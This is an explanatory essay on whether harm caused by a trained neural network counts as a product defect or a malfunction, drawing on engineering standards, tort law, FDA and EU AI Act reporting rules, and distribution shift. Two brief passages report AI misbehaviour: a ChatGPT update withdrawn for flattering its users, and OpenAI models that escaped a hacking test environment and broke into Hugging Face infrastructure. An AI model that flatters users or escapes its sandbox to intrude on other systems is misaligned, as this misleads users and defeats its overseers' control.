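# Malfunction and Trained Behaviour: What Counts as a Defect in a Learned System

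## Broken parts, design faults and trained behaviour

A product defect is a flaw that makes a product more dangerous than it ought to be. When a product hurts someone, investigators usually look for the flaw in a particular place, such as a cracked wheel, a missing bolt or a line of code with the wrong sign. This approach works poorly for neural networks, the software behind most current artificial intelligence, because their behaviour comes from examples rather than written instructions. A car or medical scanner that relies on a neural network can do harm even when its hardware, code and network all work as built, because training produced the harmful behaviour. Regulators, accident investigators and courts now have to decide whether such a product is defective.

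### Looking for the part that broke

Failure analysis starts by comparing the failed part with a sound one. In *Failure Analysis Do's and Don'ts*, Nychka (2020) tells engineering students at the University of Alberta to obtain a component that has not failed, ideally one that has never been in service, and to build a timeline of events. A textbook chapter from McGraw Hill adds that investigators should compile a full case history of the failed part and never touch the fracture surfaces or try to fit the pieces back together. If the failed part differs from the sound one, or from the drawing that both should match, and the difference can explain what happened, the investigator has found a cause and the part needs to be replaced.

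The ignition switch that General Motors fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars in the 2000s shows how well this comparison works, and how long a diagnosis can take when nobody makes it. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's specification called for a turning resistance of 15 to 25 newton-centimetres. Most of the original switches that the supplier, Delphi, tested came in below 10, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn’t Meet Specs*. Yet GM's inquiry into airbags that had failed to deploy made little progress for years. The engineer who had approved the switch told the company's safety engineers that he had never changed it, although he had. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, GM staff understood the change only after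 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and compared them. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) reports a resistance of 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for the new replacement part.

A more recent investigation went faster. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the plug two days later. The board announced in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that, on its investigators' evidence, the aircraft had taken off without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Without them, the plug had moved upward over successive flights until it came free. Investigators traced the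 problem to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the plug for rivet repairs. Nobody had made the required record, so no inspector checked that they had closed it properly.

The board's summary of the case, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and recommends fitting a design improvement to aircraft already in service. Good investigators routinely look beyond the part to the organisation responsible for it. They could do so here because the drawing showed four bolts, all of which were missing from the aeroplane.

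### What lawyers call a defect

US courts sort defects into three categories. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set them out in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Restatement summarises judge-made law and is not a statute, but many state courts follow it.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", a definition reprinted in CALI's law casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. For example, one kettle in ten thousand leaves the factory without a screw in its handle, and the handle comes off. That kettle is defective however careful the maker was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit shares it. All kettles of a certain model might have a lid that drops off when someone pours, when a cheap catch would have held it. The usual test is whether a reasonable alternative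 design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product has a warning defect when the maker fails to tell people about a danger, such as when a company sells drain cleaner without mentioning that it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach.

Even mechanical faults are sometimes hard to classify as manufacturing or design defects. The GM switches fell short of a written specification, which sounds like a manufacturing defect. But according to the internal GM report quoted in Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, most of the switches produced had this shortfall, and the responsible engineer knew of it and approved it, which sounds more like a design defect.

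An injury alone proves none of these, because people can get hurt by products that work exactly as they should. A torts text on Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that had nothing wrong with it.

### Where a network's behaviour comes from

Take the network behind a car's forward camera, whose job is to pick out vehicles on the road ahead. Its developers start with a very large collection of images. People, or other software, attach a label to each one recording where the vehicles are. The network is a long calculation that turns the pixels of an image into a guess, and the guess depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out at random values. The developers then choose an objective, the quantity that training will push down. Typically it is the average penalty for wrong guesses:

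L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of images, xᵢ is one image, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ, w) is the network's prediction when its weights are w, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between prediction and label. For each weight, the training software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower L, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with new batches of images, often hundreds of thousands of times. When the predictions on images held back from training are good enough, the developers freeze the weights and copy them into every car.

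No one writes down a rule such as "a vehicle has wheels and a rear window". Whatever rule the finished weights carry out is a by-product of the many small adjustments made in training. As OpenAI puts it in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

It is hard to work out what rule a trained network has learned, because a person can't interpret its weights by looking at them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe this difficulty in the technical paper behind that work. They made the task easier by training small language models with most of the weights forced to zero. They could then isolate the few connections that determine whether a model closes a piece of Python text with a single or a double quotation mark, and show that the model fails at the task without them. This is real progress,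 but the team could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, and its models were far smaller than commercial ones. Investigators cannot yet examine the workings of a driving network as the plaintiff's expert examined those of the GM switch.

A learned network also has no specification to check it against. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* contrasts a model that looks for cancer in scans with an ordinary function that returns the next calendar date. The date function has a precise specification, so a single wrong date is a bug even if nobody fixes it. Nobody can write a specification that gives the right output for any given scan, which is why the cancer model's developers turned to machine learning. They expect some wrong answers and would not reject the model over one of them. Kästner recommends dropping the term "model bug" and asking whether a model fits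 its task.

Kästner allows that one could treat the learned model as its own specification. That would not help an investigator, because a product that is its own specification always matches it, even when the product hits something.

### One crash, three explanations

Suppose a car with such a camera runs, without braking, into the back of a hay wagon on a country road in broad daylight. The wagon is a flat trailer piled with bales, with no cab or rear window in view. A bystander could not tell which of several quite different causes was responsible.

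The hardware or the code may be at fault. Perhaps a connector behind the windscreen worked loose and the camera sent a frozen picture. Engineers can show this by putting another car of the same model in front of the same wagon and watching it stop. Or perhaps a programming error made the brake controller discard any detection that arrived late, which engineers can find by checking the program against its written requirements. Either way the car malfunctioned, meaning that something in it departed from its specification or intended operation (engineering standards define the word more formally). Replacing the connector or correcting the code fixes the fault.

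Now suppose every car of that model misses the wagon, and the engineers find no fault in the hardware or the driving code. They then discover that a conversion script, run once two years earlier, changed the label "farm trailer" to "background" in the training data. The network was trained on thousands of examples with the wrong label, so it learned to classify hay wagons as background. This is a fault in the training process. Nothing in the car has broken, but there is still an identifiable mistake, which the engineers can fix by restoring the labels and training the network again.

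Data errors can damage a model whatever algorithm its developers use, as ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* notes in discussing work on data validation. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula for Medicaid assistance to people with developmental disabilities, and some recipients then faced sudden, drastic cuts. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes a lawyer on the case who said the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and data that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest.

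Finally, suppose the labels are right too. The collection holds a million images of road vehicles, and ten of them show a hay wagon from behind. Because the objective is an average, a network that gets all ten wrong has an error rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than one that gets them right. No overall test score would reveal it. Training settles on weights that pick out vehicles by their windows and tail lights, which works for nearly everything on the road. The developers followed their plan and the scores met the target. The car was working as trained: its behaviour is what the data, labels and objective produced, with no fault in hardware, code or deployment. (Strictly, the car with the scrambled labels was working as trained as well. The difference is that its training had departed from the plan.)

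Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a model's behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next, even after developers have dealt with the well-known problems of poor data and badly framed tasks. So in this last history, a second network trained on the same million images from different random starting weights might have braked for the wagon. The investigator would then have a failed part and a sound part to compare, as the handbooks advise, although neither would have departed from any specification.

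The line between a training fault and sound training with a bad result is also unclear. Raji and colleagues class the Idaho formula as an implementation failure because the team chose to build on a dataset it had reason to distrust. That is a judgement about care, and someone could judge developers who collected only ten pictures of hay wagons the same way. Ten looks like an oversight after the crash, but before it the hay wagon was one of thousands of rare objects the developers might have photographed.

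If a system injures someone while working as trained, it is hard to say whether the product was defective, or by what standard. "Manufacturing defect" fits poorly, since every car carries the same weights, as the maker intended. "Design defect" seems closer, but someone has to say what the better design would have been, whether more pictures of hay wagons, a radar or a lower top speed. Asking whether the product "works" does not settle the question either. Raji and colleagues considered defining that as fitness for the intended use, as living up to the seller's claims, or as meeting the expectations of the people affected, and found each definition inadequate.

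### Who has to answer

In the United States the question goes to three kinds of body, and they are not answering the same one.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, decides whether a problem that may exist across a group of vehicles poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency can require a recall, in which the maker must repair the vehicles free of charge, replace them or refund the price. The examples of safety defects in NHTSA's booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, are nearly all broken parts: steering components that snap, wheels that crack, accelerators that stick. But in a later consumer alert, NHTSA told drivers that makers must also recall vehicles over problems "governed by software" if the risk is unreasonable. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA's *Resources Related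 to Investigations and Recalls* sets targets of up to eight months for a first evaluation and up to 18 months for a full engineering analysis. A maker that disagrees with the final decision can challenge it in federal court, where the agency must prove both that a defect exists and that it is related to safety.

The NTSB determines one or more probable causes of an accident and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. In its procedural rules, the NTSB (2022) describes its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and states that their purpose is not to determine rights, liabilities or blame. It could therefore name the hay wagon's absence from the training data as a cause without calling the car defective. It also cannot make anyone act on its findings. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration decides which recommendations to enforce, and sometimes declines, as Daily Journal's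 *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains. The NTSB and NHTSA both examined the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida, but to answer different questions.

Courts decide whether the maker has to pay the person who got hurt, and the categories of defect matter to that decision. European courts apply a directive based on the safety people are entitled to expect. In the US, Congress barred the use of any part of an accident board report in a civil suit for damages, so judges and juries have to reach their own answer. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* covers a ruling that applied this bar to factual findings as well as conclusions. A recall does not compensate injured people either, and its remedies are in addition to those available under other law. A jury can therefore find a defect in a car that the regulator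 has not recalled, and the owner of a recalled car who sues over an injury must still prove the case.

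## What counts as a malfunction in engineering standards and incident-reporting rules

Courts and recall authorities look for defects, while engineers and the officials who collect accident reports more often want to know whether a product malfunctioned. In the United States, if a medical device has hurt nobody, its maker must report a dangerous malfunction but has no such duty if the device worked as intended. Some American courts let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, and the EU's revised liability directive presumes a defect if the malfunction was obvious. A neural network that does harm while working as trained has malfunctioned under some definitions but not others.

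### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the ways computer systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong number into the frost-protection setting of a heating controller. The wrong number is a fault, and it lies dormant all summer. On the first freezing night, the controller reads it and sets a target of minus 5 degrees instead of plus 5, which is an error. If the boiler stays off and the pipes burst, the heating has failed. But if the owner has already turned the heating up by hand, the error doesn't affect the radiators and nobody notices it.

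The chain repeats wherever one component relies on another. In the earlier example, the car's camera network overlooked a hay wagon. For the braking software, that failure is an external fault. The software then wrongly registers the road as empty, and the car drives on. A radar might have detected the wagon, but a second copy of the same network would have overlooked it too. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical backup channels protect against hardware that breaks at random, whereas protecting against a repeatable design fault requires channels with separate designs.

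Under this scheme, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Suppose the specification required the network to find 99.9 per cent of the vehicles in a test collection, and it did. The car is still supposed to stop for a hay wagon, so the crash is a failure, and it reveals a fault in the specification, which was incomplete. But somebody then has to decide what the system was for, sometimes only after seeing the damage. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

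They define a fault just as broadly, as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and they include faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice. These are bad decisions, generally trade-offs to save money or keep performance acceptable, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. The decision to stop at ten pictures of hay wagons could be one. Under this definition, an investigator can find a fault behind almost any harmful behaviour that training produces, so a court or regulator can learn little from that finding about whether the developers should have known better.

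The paper lists "malfunction" among the everyday words for failures and "defect" among those for faults. In that vocabulary, a malfunction is an event and a defect is a condition that existed beforehand. The paper also separates a single failure from a dependability failure, in which a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. Each scan that a network misreads is a failure, but a network that misreads one scan in a hundred may still be dependable if its users agreed to accept that rate.

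### How the vehicle standards divide the problem

Car engineers work with a narrower idea of malfunction, and they have a separate standard for the cases it leaves out.

ISO 26262 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for functional safety in road vehicles, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, meaning that they fail or behave in a way their designers did not intend. Failures can be random, as when a memory chip corrupts a value, or systematic, as when every car has the same programming mistake. Engineers list what each malfunction could do, such as apply the brakes at motorway speed, and rate it by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. Worse ratings require more rigorous development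 and testing.

That leaves out hazards that arise when every part of a car works as designed. For example, low sun can blind a camera, or a radar can mistake a metal plate in the road for an obstacle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the specification or performance that cause a hazard without a fault, and with misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. An insufficiency does no harm until something in the surroundings exposes it, which the standard calls the triggering condition. In the hay wagon crash, the insufficiency is the network's reliance on windows and tail lights, and the triggering condition is a trailer that has neither.

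This looks a lot like the dormant fault and its activation in the 2004 paper. The difference is mostly in the naming. ISO 21448 uses "insufficiency" for what Avižienis and colleagues would call a development fault, so engineers can deal with it without first agreeing that anything was wrong with the car.

Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. For known hazards, they improve the function or restrict where drivers can use it. They look for unknown hazards with road tests and simulation, and stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a crash reveals an unknown hazard, such as a hay wagon on the road, that hazard becomes known and the maker has to address it.

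The two standards are hard to separate for learned components. If a script had scrambled the hay wagon labels, the crash would resemble a systematic failure under ISO 26262, because the mistake was made during development, affects every car and could be removed by a correction. If the labels were right but there were too few pictures, the crash would fall under ISO 21448. The cars would behave identically on the road in both cases, so an engineer would have to look at the training data to tell which standard applied.

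ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and addresses insufficient outputs from a learned component alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also gives guidance specific to machine learning, especially on how developers should specify what a dataset must contain, check that it does, and maintain it. A team that followed it would have to explain in writing why its dataset was good enough for the roads where the car would drive. Other parts cover the safety argument for the trained model and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard, while practice is still settling.

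### Can software malfunction at all?

Some philosophers think that software, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) first distinguishes two ways ordinary objects can go wrong. An object dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of an object of that type. For example, a starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An object misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. The paper's example is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

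To call something dysfunctional is to compare it with others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if all guns of that model miss as often. But copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so if one copy behaves differently from the rest, the cause must lie in the hardware or in another program, such as the compiler that translated the code for the machine.

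Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Every copy of the program adds correctly, so the mistake is in the design, and only the designer can be held responsible for it. They also cite a real case from 2008, when an update to the online game *EVE Online* stopped several thousand computers from booting. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed to start.

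Floridi and colleagues allow one loose sense in which a type of software can misfunction. Suppose a version of Microsoft Word restarted whenever someone switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text, and a rival word processor did not. The restart would be an avoidable side effect of Word. If no rival existed, people could compare Word with a possible version of itself that lacked the problem. But Floridi and colleagues doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because it always results from an error in the design or the specification.

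Part of this applies directly to neural networks. Every car gets the same weights, so no car's copy is worse than another's at spotting hay wagons. The claim that software will always satisfy its design is harder to apply. With the adding program, a reader can compare the intended formula with the code and point to the plus sign. No such comparison is possible with a network, because nobody wrote out a design for its behaviour.

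The training plan, meaning the data, the labels, the objective and the structure of the network, is a more promising candidate for the design than the weights are. Calling the weights the design is no more useful to an investigator than treating a model as its own specification. Engineers care about the difference between the network with too few hay wagons, which matches its plan, and the one with scrambled labels, which does not.

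But a training plan doesn't determine a single program. In the work on underspecification described earlier, Google Research found that networks trained in the same way can behave differently in use. Two networks from one plan are then rather like two starter motors from one factory, in that one can be less reliable than the other. If the plan defines the type, a learned network can dysfunction, which Floridi and colleagues held to be impossible for software. Their examples are all programs that people wrote by hand, and they could answer that each set of weights is a type of its own. That would save their thesis but somewhat weaken its point, because they trace software malfunctions to a designer's error, and no designer chose the learned network's behaviour.

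The main alternative is to judge a thing by its purpose. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher whose work on biological functions Floridi and colleagues dispute, holds that members of a functional category "can always be defective". A brake that doesn't stop the car is still a brake, but a defective one. By the same reasoning, a network sold to detect vehicles fails in its function when it overlooks one, regardless of its weights or training plan. The engineers' definition of failure fits this view because it refers to a system's function, not its written description.

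De Haas and Houkes (2025) observe in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that if every software failure that isn't a hardware failure is a design error, software engineers have wider responsibilities than the makers of other things. They reject the argument for this view because, they say, it assumes that software is self-contained and that it determines the behaviour of the machine running it, and neither is true of modern programs and processors. In a summary of the paper, they write that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it "generally do not have a single, clear answer". The developers of a neural network have even less control, because they choose the data and the objective but the training software sets the weights.

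Judging by function seems the better approach for learned systems, since it at least allows an investigator to say that something went wrong. It doesn't settle how well the system has to work, since nobody expects a camera to find every vehicle in thick fog. Floridi and colleagues rely on what people can "justifiably" expect of a type, and leave a full account of this for later. *Miscomputation*, an earlier paper by two of them (Fresco and Primiero, 2013), treats malfunction as only one of several ways a computation can go wrong.

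### When serving was at fault: Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic then found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models and published a postmortem explaining them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

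To see how good weights can produce bad answers, it helps to know what happens after training. The company copies the finished weights to many servers. Serving software sends each request to one of them, runs the calculation and assembles the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The weights give each possible next token i a score sᵢ, and in the simplest case the software turns the scores into probabilities:

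p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The sum runs over all possible tokens j. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the weights give "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent and "Lyon" 3 per cent. If a bug in the selection step discards the most likely token, the user will probably read "Lyon". Retraining the model would not fix this, because the weights already give the right answer the highest probability.

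Several things pointed to a fault in serving rather than training. The trouble was intermittent, as InfoQ reports, and at least one of the bugs concerned which server a request reached. A flaw in the weights should appear on every server that runs them. Intermittence alone would not have been enough evidence, because a learned flaw can also look intermittent if it affects only some questions. A stronger test runs the same question through the same weights on different servers, with many repetitions because random sampling makes even the answers of a model with no fault vary. This is the old method of comparing a failed part with a sound one, and it was available here because the same model was supposed to perform equally well wherever it ran.

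The repair is also evidence. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each. It declared the incident over on 17 September. So Anthropic traced the decline to particular bugs in its infrastructure and dealt with it there.

The diagnosis was slow, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Three bugs were active over roughly the same weeks, in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. Avižienis and colleagues call faults of this sort elusive because they appear only under rare combinations of conditions, such as heavy load, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. Such faults are harder to find in language models, which sometimes give poor answers even without a bug.

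This was a malfunction under every definition so far, although people might disagree about what malfunctioned. Users received a worse service than Anthropic intended, so in the engineers' terms the service failed. Floridi and colleagues would presumably say that the fault was in the systems around the model rather than in the model itself, as in their example of correct code and a faulty compiler. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering its users was a different kind of problem, because the flattery was a product of training.

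### Reporting a malfunction to the FDA

In the United States, federal regulations define a malfunction of a medical device as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The definition appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the rules under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. The specifications include every claim in the labelling, and the intended performance is the use for which the maker labels or markets the device. A separate FDA rule in the same code, on the surveillance of devices already on sale, defines "device failure" in much the same way.

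A manufacturer has to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, whether or not the device malfunctioned. The rule lists malfunction as one possible cause, alongside "improper or inadequate design", labelling and user error. The definition of malfunction matters when nobody has been seriously hurt, because the manufacturer then has to report only if the device malfunctioned and a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Hospitals need to report only the deaths and serious injuries under the federal definition of a reportable event.

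Suppose a company sells a program that reads mammograms and is labelled as finding 92 per cent of cancers. The program misses one, and the radiologist catches it. The label implies 80 misses in every 1,000 cancers, so the company could reasonably treat this as one of them and file nothing, though one could argue that the program didn't "perform as intended" because it was meant to find cancers.

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data, and the program finds only 75 per cent of cancers there. The program no longer performs as its label states at that hospital, which seems to be a malfunction under the federal definition. But each miss looks just like the misses the label allows for. In a year with 50 cancers, the hospital would have 12 or 13 misses instead of the expected 4, and someone would have to count them to notice. A system that collects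 reports of single events is badly suited to detecting this, especially because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for devices that use machine learning. They concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. One gap they identify is performance that declines because the patients or the data have changed since training. A low count of reported malfunctions is therefore weak evidence that a learned device works well.

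### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act and the OECD's definitions

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on loans, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

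The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) treats a system as malfunctioning if any of its functions does not perform as intended, or if it falls short of the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's definition, but the Commission extends it to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

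The draft is less clear on how an incident differs from a malfunction. It describes an incident as a deviation in performance that was not "planned/programmed". This description fits trained behaviour poorly, because a network working as trained hasn't deviated from anything its developers programmed. The draft also interprets the Act as implying that a malfunction is not an incident, but advises against treating the distinction as strict.

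The draft guidance's examples are more helpful. Its list of what counts as an incident or a malfunction begins with "misclassifications" and also includes drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The draft also describes a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor overlooks an illness, and a recruitment system that rejects well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. Training can produce either error even when the code has no fault. If the final guidance keeps these examples, a provider will find it hard to justify not reporting a serious harm by arguing that its system worked as trained.

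The duty to report applies only if the harm is serious and it is at least likely that it would not have happened without the incident or malfunction. The draft also excludes harm that results from users' own unexpected errors. For AI systems that are medical devices, the Act's duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own reporting rules. That regulation defines an incident broadly enough to include "any undesirable side-effect", so a device can be involved in an incident while working as its maker intended.

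The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, avoids the difficulty by defining incidents as events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. The Commission's draft quotes this definition. "Development" covers harm that results from how people built the system, including their choice of training data. "Use" covers harm done with a system that works well, such as fraud committed with a convincing fake voice. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. Its definitions are for monitoring and comparing incidents, and do not themselves oblige a company to report anything.

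The rules therefore differ most when trained behaviour has nearly hurt someone:

| Rules | Trained behaviour seriously injures someone | Trained behaviour nearly does so |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | The manufacturer must report it, malfunction or not | The manufacturer must report it only if it counts as a malfunction and a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, as the draft guidance reads it | The provider of a high-risk system must report it (medical devices follow their own rules) | No duty to report |
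| OECD definitions | An AI incident | An AI hazard |

A provider normally has 15 days to report under the AI Act, 10 if someone has died, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists overwriting the training datasets as one factor in judging whether an alteration is of this kind. This is a sensible precaution for learned systems, since the training data may be the closest equivalent to a broken part that an investigator can find.

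None of this is in routine use yet. Providers were to start reporting in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which invited comments until 7 November 2025. The Commission still described the guidance as under preparation when it proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments became law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the number and date given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, so it presumably starts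 on the same dates.

A different article of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody intended them to leave the test environment, but breaking into computers was the skill under test, so whether they malfunctioned is debatable. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future cases.

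## How distribution shift and learned shortcuts cause failures with no fault present

A network that scored well in testing can still fail often in use, even though nothing in it has broken, if the new examples differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It does the most damage when the network has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right.

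### What a good test score promises

Training examples are a sample from some wider population, the training distribution. If P(x, y) is the share of that population made up of input x with label y, the average penalty that training lowers is roughly

R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

where f is the network and ℓ the penalty, as before, and the sum runs over every possible pair. On the road or in a hospital the cases follow some other distribution, Q, and the error that matters there is

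R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Nothing in training involves Q. A case that hardly affects R_P can dominate R_Q if it is common in use. Hay wagons made up 0.001 per cent of the training images in the earlier example, but they might be 2 per cent of the vehicles on farm roads at harvest. A network that misses all of them would make this mistake 2,000 times as often on those roads as its test score implied.

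Developers normally test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection as its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, so it does not cover data from other distributions.

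Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the hospital's new scanner made its mammograms look different, but a picture of a tumour still showed a tumour.

In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the cases with each label look the same as before. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia rates of 34.2 per cent in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2 per cent in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Suppose a network catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other patients. At Mount Sinai's rate, 82 per cent of its alarms would be right. At the NIH's rate, only 10 per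 cent would be right, even though the same network would have the same error rates for patients with and without pneumonia.

Concept shift means the right answer for the same input changes. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays recorded pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the NIH's. Identical X-rays could therefore have different labels in the two collections. The hospitals differed by concept shift as well as label shift, and probably by covariate shift too, since their images looked different.

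A shift can also happen while a product is in use. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a trained network whose score on standard X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The researchers considered vaccination, age, sex and severity of illness as possible reasons, and suggested that the network may not have generalised well, so the passage of time may not fully explain the drop.

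### How training comes to prefer a shortcut

Suppose developers want a car to tell cows from deer at the roadside, because deer are more likely to jump out. Half their photos show cows and half show deer. In 95 per cent of the photos the background matches the animal, with cows on pasture and deer in front of trees. The animal's shape gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, since some animals are far away or half hidden. If the two cues go wrong independently, 1,000 training photos divide up like this:

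| | Shape is right | Shape is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background is right | 855 | 95 |
| Background is wrong | 45 | 5 |

A network that uses only the background makes 50 mistakes, compared with 100 for one that uses only the shape. Training moves the weights towards fewer mistakes, so it favours the background. Using both cues doesn't reduce the mistakes further, because the background is right in 95 of the 140 photos where they conflict, and the best policy is to follow it in every conflict. The shape can then affect the network's confidence but not its answer.

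A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. The developers take their test photos from the same collection, so the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of those as well, and the network scores 95 per cent. If a colleague had somehow built a network that used only shape, it would have scored 90 per cent and the team would have rejected it. The results look very different on other roads:

| Where the car drives | Background matches the animal | Network using background | Network using shape |
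|---|---|---|---|
| Roads like those in the photos | 95% | 95% right | 90% right |
| Open moor, with the same view behind both animals | No information | 50% right | 90% right |
| A region where cows graze among trees and deer feed in fields | 5% | 5% right | 90% right |

The network is still applying the rule that worked best on its training data, but it does no better than chance on the moor and far worse than chance in the last region.

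The developers could have fixed the data by adding only 56 photos of cows among trees and deer in fields to every thousand. The background would then have matched the animal in 950 of 1,056 photos, just under 90 per cent, so shape would have become the better cue. But the developers would first have had to realise that the background mattered, and their test score gave them no reason to check.

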